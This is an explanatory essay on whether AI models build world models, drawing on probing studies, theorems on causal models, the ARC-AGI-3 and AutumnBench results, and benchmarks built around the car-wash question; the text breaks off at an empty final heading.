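A network can use an internal board to choose moves without relying on that board when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this, called an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some conclusions over others when the data allow several.

In the Othello version, the researchers assign 0 or 1 at random to every board, train the network further on 100 examples, and look at its answers for other move lists. There is no right answer for a board it hasn't seen, but if the network bases its answers on the board, two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same answer. Repeating this with many random assignments shows which positions the network treats as alike.

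A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained one was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which suggests that it had kept mainly what it needed to predict the next move. What it kept was still useful, since after further training it could tell which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that started from scratch.

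The main experiment concerned planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. For a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

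The network then received small sets of examples of new quantities, calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on those masses, positions and velocities would give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The network also did badly when the researchers trained it to predict the force itself. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's force predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on a mass, not on distance. When the program was given predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. The five formulas show that the network had made accurate forecasts without acquiring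 a usable notion of force. They probably aren't five laws that the network had learned, since the program will return a formula even for erratic predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned their order. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances it needed to calculate the force.

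Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers ordinary numbers, with some noise added to make the networks more robust. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, probes could read the force better than the shape. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that Newton's law requires when the sun's mass is fixed.

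The network with the longer memory made better predictions, even though its internal picture of an orbit was closer to Kepler's. An ellipse predicts an undisturbed orbit well, but predicting what would happen if a passing star pulled the planet off course requires knowing the force. Liu and colleagues used probes to find the force in the short-memory network, but they did not test whether the network could use it for a new task.

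### The same tests on general-purpose models

Most of these networks were small and learned from a single kind of data. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough clues to fix the seating. They then gave it two differently worded sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether further statements were possible under each set. GPT-4's answers for the sampled statements were consistent between the two sets in only 21% of cases.

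In a 2025 test, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the force at the other moments, and most of the results were poor. Their training data surely included Newton's law, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise a case of gravity without a hint. It covered only five solar systems.

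Both results concern models well behind those of late 2026, so neither is a good basis for judging the newer ones. The methods are easy to apply to newer models, however, because the seating test needs only a model's answers, not access to its internal activity.

### What a capable enough agent must have learned

The experiments show that a network can succeed at its task without an accurate model of the world, but two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that some kinds of success require one.

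In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must keep making good decisions after its environment changes. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so judging their risk requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. If its decisions are nearly the best, it must have learned an approximate causal model.

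The proof extracts the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose someone tells the agent that one change will happen with probability *p* and another otherwise, and gradually raises *p*. At some value of *p*, the agent may switch from one decision to another. The two decisions are equally good at that value, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these switching points reveal which variables affect which, and how strongly.

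The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, though someone may tell it what has changed. Its decision must not affect the environment, which suits a diagnosis better than a drive across town. This last restriction may no longer be necessary, since *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". (Mediation here means that a decision affects the outcome through the environment.)

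*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. For example, a robot pushes a door that opens on 70% of attempts. For its next 100 attempts, it can choose between two goals, having the door open at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so as *k* increases, it will switch from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 70. An observer can then infer the 70% from the robot's choices alone.

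The theorem limits the error of such an estimate:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If P is 0.7, *n* is 100 and the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the error is at most 7 percentage points. With 1,000 steps, it is at most about 2 points. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a lot about what its actions do.

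This proof requires an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything relevant and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Neither theorem implies that ordinary training will produce such an agent. The 2025 theorem shows that an observer could recover a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The models in both theorems describe what actions or changes do in general, so they don't determine where a particular boat would have landed in a particular hidden current.

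The taxi experiment does not contradict the theorems either. The network trained on shortest routes performed well only while it stayed on them, so its 99% success rate on ordinary trips did not require a good map. A high score supports stronger conclusions when the model achieves it under many different changes. Developers can therefore force an agent off its plan and see whether it recovers. They can also bring it to the same situation in two ways, for example with two series of commands that leave a computer with identical files, and check whether it treats the same next steps as possible.

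## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The networks that learned Othello and the streets of Manhattan had millions of examples. A player who starts an unfamiliar game without instructions has none, and has to work out the rules by pressing buttons and watching what happens. Researchers use such games to compare how people and AI models build a world model from scratch. People were far ahead in 2025, but by September 2026 an AI model needed fewer moves than the median human player on nearly every level of one well-known set of games.

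### Exploring first, then taking a test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. Some resemble old Atari games, and others imitate a growing plant or the building of a sandcastle. A player can press arrow keys, click on a square, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results.

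The researchers call their procedure WorldTest. The player first explores a world for as long as they like, with no goal and no score, knowing only what type of test will follow. The test then takes place in a modified version of that world. There are three types for each world, which makes 129 tasks:

- **Hidden frame:** the player watches a sequence with parts of the picture covered, and chooses from six options what is behind the cover at the end.
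- **Changed rule:** one rule changes during play, and the player has to say when. A late answer earns part of the marks and a premature one earns nothing.
- **Planning:** the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without the reset button.

Warrier and colleagues compare these tasks to what a cook can do in a familiar kitchen, such as judging when a covered pot is ready or noticing that someone has moved the knives. The player doesn't know during exploration which arrangement to aim for or which rule will change, so learning what works for one goal is not enough.

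The 517 human participants outperformed five leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in every world and on every type of task. Twenty people attempted each task, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their scores rather than the average, so about four in five attempts scored no higher. On a task marked only as right or wrong, the human score is therefore perfect if about a quarter of the people succeed.

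The researchers chose this baseline because online participants vary a lot in how hard they try, and they wanted to represent a person who was paying attention. But anyone who reached the 80th percentile on all 129 tasks would be exceptional. The result shows that the models did worse than capable people, but it doesn't show how they compared with the average participant. People also saw the worlds as a moving picture, while the models read them as lists of colour names and had one attempt per task.

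People used the reset button to run experiments. Someone who resets a world, repeats the same moves and changes only the last one can see what that move does. In a world without chance, this directly answers a counterfactual question. People's moves before and after a reset had a similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4 never used the reset button in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models' written reasoning suggests that they treated clicks and key presses, but not waiting or resetting, as ways to learn about a world.

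This doesn't prove that resets made people better. The researchers acknowledge that proving it would take an experiment, such as one that removed the reset button for some participants.

The models also failed to revise their rules in response to contradictory evidence, especially in the hidden-frame tasks. For example, if a block always moved right during exploration but moves left in the visible part of the test, a model might write that this contradicts its rule and still choose the picture in which the block has moved right. Warrier and colleagues found this pattern by reading the models' reasoning, so it explains some of the errors, but it's unclear what share.

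### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by not telling the player the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 135 games in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The instructions tell an AI model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

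The designers left words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games, which rely only on ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that chase things. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add new rules or combine earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private to make it harder for developers to train on them.

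Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

In the report's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100. The AI system's score is (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions, it would have scored 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. A level the system doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels count for more. In official tests, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the run in the example would end after 50 actions and score zero.

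Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or calculate for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

The human baseline has changed since the launch. It was originally set by the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the lowest number of actions, so a very good human score was partly luck. The foundation therefore switched to the median player on each level, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels can make up for one weak level. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

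The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, testers solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten testers of one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. The median also includes only those who completed the level in question, so it is a higher standard than the typical tester reached.

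### From under 1% to 100%

Four leading models took the test for the technical report, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two slightly newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what a button did but couldn't turn that into a rule about the game. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both actions work by its sixth step but never combined them into a plan.

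The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball.

In another game, Opus 4.7's early success was poor evidence of what it had learned, as the taxi network's legal turns were. The first level was forgiving enough that the model finished it in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

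Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models.

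| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A score of 100% means roughly that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the median player, although a very efficient level can offset a weaker one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with its provider's harness, used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

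Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished.

Many other models remained far behind. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.1% in September and, in October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4%. The list doesn't show which harness was used for each score, and differences in harness may account for part of the gap.

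One objection is that the newer models may have been trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of the same type, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

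Practice would make the ARC-AGI-3 scores a weaker guide to how a model handles, for example, an unfamiliar accounting system. The scores would still be meaningful, since a model has to discover the rules of private games it has not seen. People also get better at puzzle games by playing them. The Witness results are from July and don't include GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

### Why memory made such a difference

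The standard harness keeps only the model's written notes from one move to the next. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it no longer fits in the context window.

A player often discovers a rule by comparing moves that were far apart. Suppose a model presses a button, sees no effect and leaves the press out of its notes. Ten moves later, a gate opens. A model that still has the whole history can connect the two events, but one that has only its notes may have to start experimenting again.

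Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the history of the game. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same setting, it used about half as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) with the provider's harness.

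The setup seems to have mattered for an earlier model too. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that the model could beat Opus 5 with the company's latest programming interface and two additional settings.

Recorded games suggest that a model with only its notes can abandon rules it had correctly recognised. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) found that Astra later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised in the public games with the standard harness, but only 4 of 132 with the provider's. The comparison is rough because the provider's harness reveals less of the model's reasoning. Astra finished 12 of the 25 public games with the standard harness and all 25 with the provider's.

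Press reports, including TNW's launch coverage, often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

ARC Prize originally reported only scores without special harnesses, because a harness can contain a lot of human help. In an early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Chollet now rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

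Human testers remembered their earlier moves, so comparing a model with people is fairer when the model can also recall its own. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Changing the harness can move a model's score by 30 percentage points or more, so people who want to use a model for real work need to test it with the harness they will run.

### Notes and programs that model a game

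In ARC Prize's recorded runs, Astra kept compact notes. It gave each object a short label, recorded positions as coordinates and wrote plans in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by their colour. Opus 5 had already written algebraic equations in July for how objects were reflected. Such notes record a model's assumptions about the game precisely, which makes it easier to find the one that a surprising result contradicts.

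A model can go further and write its rules as a program, known as an executable world model. Liu and colleagues list some of the rules of one public game:

- If the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the character moves one cell left.
- If gravity points up and the cell above is clear, the character moves up.
- Clicking a green support removes it.

A program containing these rules would predict that if gravity points up, removing a green support directly above the character makes the character rise. The AI system can run the program on every move it has made so far and compare the predictions with what happened. A mismatch means a rule is wrong or missing. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the system can use it to find a sequence of moves that should win, and make those moves in the game.

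This explains how a system can be so efficient by ARC-AGI-3's measure. The program can try thousands of sequences without any of them counting as an action. People can also think ahead without using up actions, but the human testers had no computer to run code on and no scratch pad.

ARC Prize saw Astra work this way when it gave the model a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program to find its way through the maze. It later added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the game. "The Duck", a small open model from Tufa Labs, also plays by writing and running Python code. It won the first interim prize for open-source entries, which ARC Prize (2026) awarded for work up to the end of June.

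A program can reproduce everything that has happened and still be wrong about what comes next. Opus 4.7's belief about teleporting lasted a whole level because nothing in that level contradicted it. Repeating moves that already work will not reveal such an error, so a system has to find and try a move for which two plausible programs predict different results.

### What people say while they play

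To find out how people learn these games, Liu and colleagues asked online participants to talk continuously as they played, and reminded them after about ten seconds of silence. The researchers compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 250 published runs by AI models, 150 of which used special harnesses. An AI model did much of the classification, and the researchers found few errors when they checked samples by hand.

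People often described a rule only roughly. In the maze game, one player said that an enemy was following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it would be. AI systems tended to be more exact. One system listed five row coordinates for a patrolling enemy and worked out that it returned to its starting point every eight moves. Rough descriptions appeared in 50.0% of human games and in 14.3% of 119 successful AI runs.

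Those 119 runs came from three harnesses. Two of them, Schema and OPINE-World, have the model build an executable world model, and a program cannot run on the rule that an enemy follows "somewhere behind". The difference may reflect the harnesses as much as how the models would play without them. A rough rule takes less effort to find and is often enough for a plan. Liu and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in worlds too complex to model exactly, where they would also have to use rough rules.

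People also explored more often without a specific hypothesis to test. For example, a player may click on a new purple object just to see what happens. Such exploration made up 40.6% of the actions that people took at least partly to gain information, compared with 10.7% for the AI systems. Both groups tested a specific hypothesis in about 49% of these actions. But the researchers put another 35.5% of the AI systems' actions of this kind in a mixed category that they hardly ever used for people. If much of that category was open exploration, the real difference is smaller.

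The two groups were alike in other ways. People compared a game with something familiar in 25.7% of their runs, and AI systems did so in 21.8%. Both sometimes guessed a rule before seeing it in action, though the AI systems did so somewhat more often.

The researchers recorded 593 false beliefs about the rules in the successful AI runs and only 15 in the human games. These counts don't show how often each group was wrong, because AI systems write down their beliefs in notes, code and reasoning, while people say only part of what they think. Written records can be incomplete too. Liu and colleagues found evidence that Astra had recognised 77.5% of the rules with the standard harness but only 41.2% with its provider's harness, where it won far more games but much of its reasoning was hidden.

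The shares of false beliefs that players later corrected are easier to compare. People corrected 11 of 15 and AI systems corrected 451 of 593, or about three-quarters in each case. Newer models can evidently revise their rules, which the models of 2025 often failed to do in AutumnBench. But all of these runs ended in success, and a player who never corrects an important mistake is less likely to finish, so the shares would probably be lower if they included failed runs.

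### Chance, hidden facts and irreversible mistakes

ARC Prize says its games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result. A single clear exception therefore refutes a rule, and a player who returns to an earlier state can find out exactly what another move would have done.

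Chance makes a game's rules harder to learn. Suppose a plant grows seven times out of ten when the player waters it. A program with the rule "watering makes the plant grow" will be wrong three times out of ten. If it drops the rule after one exception, it loses a useful rule, but if it tolerates exceptions, it may not detect when the rule changes. To tell chance from a changed rule, it has to repeat the action and estimate how often it works. Resetting the game doesn't help much, because the next attempt may turn out differently even if the player does exactly the same thing.

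AutumnBench includes 17 worlds that involve chance and a test for noticing a changed rule. The models of 2025 did better in the worlds with chance than in the others, while people did about equally well in both. Chance evidently does not make every world harder for a model, perhaps because the two groups of worlds differ in other ways. To see how a new model handles uncertainty, a developer can run it on AutumnBench and score the two groups separately, since an ARC-AGI-3 score will not show this.

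Liu and colleagues also recommend games with delayed effects and causes that the player cannot see. Many of the current rules have immediate effects near where the player acted. The rules that matter in a workplace are often harder to observe. For example, a program that changes a setting may cause no trouble until payroll runs at the end of the month.

In ARC-AGI-3, a bad move wastes a few actions or, at worst, an attempt, but an agent that learns to use a company's files by trial and error could permanently delete something. It is safer to let the agent experiment on a copy that people can restore, and to keep a full record of its actions and their results. Before giving it access to the real system, developers can change a rule in the copy without telling the agent and see whether it notices.

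The games also leave out nearly everything people know about daily life, because their designers wanted to test learning rather than knowledge. A model that can work out the rules of these games may still overlook an ordinary fact about the real world.

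## Whether to walk or drive to the car wash: facts that nobody states

A car wash can clean a car only if the car is there. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. The post spread quickly, and *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports 943 comments on it in one technology forum.

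The software company Opper then put the question to 53 models, which had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of them said walk. Most of these explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wrong every time. Across these 530 tries, the models were right 106 times, or one in five.

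People did much better. When the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice through its feedback platform, 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich says they had two buttons and no time to think, but he doesn't say who they were or how Rapidata recruited them. He compares them with GPT-5, which was right in seven tries out of ten, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 changed its answer between tries, while each person answered only once, so the 71.5% may consist largely of people who would choose to drive every time.

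### What the question leaves out

The question leaves out where the car is and the fact that it has to come along. AI researchers have known that such facts cause trouble since 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described how a program might reason about actions in formal logic. To prove that someone could look up a telephone number and then make the call, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a program might need as many as *n* × *m* statements of this kind. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

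The car wash is a simple example, because walking there moves the owner but not the car. McCarthy later described the related qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to succeed. Goodman's match, which needs conditions such as oxygen and dry weather to light, raises the same problem. Jo and others who discuss the car wash use "frame problem" more loosely, to mean the problem of knowing which unstated facts matter.

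A language model learns many such facts from text, so nobody has to write them in. But it still has to use the right one at the right moment.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why speakers can leave so much out. He proposed that they expect one another to cooperate by saying as much as the listener needs and no more, and by being truthful, relevant and clear. In one of his examples, a man standing beside a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The man can infer that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because otherwise the reply would not help him. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, applies Grice's idea to the viral question. Since the speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the car is with its owner and runs.

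Grice's account might also explain some of the people who said walk. Cooperative speakers rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so a listener may look for an interpretation in which walking makes sense. For example, the car might already be at the car wash. Others were probably careless. The survey recorded only people's choices, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How distance competes with the car

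To find out what a model is responding to, researchers can change one part of the question at a time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, began with the distance. They used seven open models, for which they could calculate the exact probability of each answer, and scored each model's preference as

score = log [ P(walk) / P(drive) ]

A positive score means the model favours walking, a negative score means it favours driving, and 0 means it favours neither. The researchers calculated the score for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

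In all seven models, the car wash score fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the coffee score did. The unstated need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount without changing its shape. If that need governed a model's answer, the score would be negative at every distance and would hardly vary.

Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by odds of about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, it still favoured walking by about 130 to 1. The need to bring the car had a large effect, but not enough to outweigh the model's preference for walking short distances. The first distance at which the model favoured driving was 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

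GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its curve had the same shape as the others, and the constraint lowered it slightly less than it lowered Qwen3-32B's. The model got the right answer because its preference for walking was already weak, even for coffee 10 metres away. In Opper's test, where it had to give a reason, it answered "drive" only once in ten tries.

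These scores measure a model's immediate preference, before it has written any reasoning, so they may not apply to models that reason at length. A model with a gradual curve can also still choose correctly. In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that did not offer the service the customer needed. Price affected the models' preferences in the same gradual way, but five of six models still rejected the shop at every price, because the missing service lowered their preference for it enough.

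The researchers also measured how widespread such errors are with their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Most of its 500 questions set an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement. When the requirement applied, 14 models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst, at 61.5%, when something had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. On the other kinds of question, such as those about closed shops or objects too heavy to carry, they averaged between 82% and 93%. The viral question therefore makes models look worse at noticing unstated facts than they generally are.

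Accuracy also depended on the strength of the misleading cue. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy was 70.0% when the cue was strong (the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door"), 76.1% when moderate and 84.3% when weak. An obvious cue had a similar effect in some of the policy questions described earlier.

### Saying "drive" for the wrong reason

Perplexity's Sonar was one of the 11 models that answered correctly on Opper's first try. The reason it gave was that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them takes energy. In each of the ten later tries, it gave much the same reasoning but recommended walking.

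A model may also answer "drive" because it tends to recommend driving. Changing the errand, rather than repeating the question, will reveal this. Suppose the user is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now answer "walk", while one that favours driving will still answer "drive".

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 such pairs. In each pair, a small edit to the scenario removes the constraint. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. This is similar to editing one square of the Othello network's internal board. Because the rest of the question stays the same, a consistent change in the answer must come from the edited fact.

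From the two versions the researchers calculate selectivity, which is how much more often a model gives the answer a hidden constraint requires when the constraint applies than when it does not:

selectivity = P(constrained answer | constraint applies) − P(constrained answer | constraint does not apply)

A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that answers at random. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the constrained answer every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The table shows this calculation for some of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026, and for their human raters. The last column is calculated from unrounded rates.

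| | Constrained answer when the constraint applies | Constrained answer when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

All ten models applied a nonexistent constraint more often than they missed a real one. A test that included only the version of each question in which the constraint applies would therefore have overrated all ten. It would also have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, although that model came fourth in selectivity.

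DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is also inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the benchmark's scenarios. They started with 141 candidates and kept a scenario only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the answer. The raters were trained and paid, which probably helps explain why they seem so much more reliable than Rapidata's 10,000 respondents.

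Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, but in practice one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes only a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash to clean the car has to go back for it. A user could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint, to a more selective model that sometimes did. That preference would be harder to justify if the unnecessary precaution were expensive, such as hiring a van to move a lamp.

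Scenarios like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination, were again the hardest. The ten models answered these correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average only 46% of the models' answers were to drive.

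### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

In one of its wrong answers to Opper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the user needed to take the car through an automatic wash, but then recommended walking. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, so the error must have come from how it used that knowledge.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is generally so. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, published in July, has 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, each containing figures that suggest a calculation. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in a funnel with an open bottom, and the user asks how many trips that takes and what they cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park game tokens and asks how much change to expect. To pass, a model has to point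 out the problem and decline to make the plan.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more figures.

These scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests for their difficulty. They tested each candidate on four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept requests that these models failed. If a model identified the problem in a request, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. No people took the test, and they might miss the problem too, since some requests are long and full of numbers.

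The marking is also strict. A model fails if it warns that the sand will run out of the funnel but still works out the number of trips, even though some users would be content with that answer. GLM-5.1 scored 27.1%, but it responded in this way to another 44.0% of the requests, so many of its failed answers did point out the problem.

To find out what the models knew, Wu and colleagues went back to the cases in which four of them had noticed the problem but complied. They removed the story and the figures and asked only whether the impossible step was feasible. The models gave a correct explanation in 90% to 97% of cases. Their first answers had already shown that they recognised the problem, so this result is not very surprising. The experiment leaves out the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, where a lack of knowledge would be the more natural explanation.

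Another of their experiments does cover those cases. When the researchers added an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, the share of requests that GLM-5.1 carried out without objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's share fell from 43.0% to 5.0%. The instruction contained no facts about funnels or tokens, so when a model then explained the problem correctly, it must already have had those facts.

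Jo found something similar with the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user to walk in all 20 tries. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The question is leading, but it gives the model no information about cars that it couldn't have worked out already.

### Prompts that seem to help

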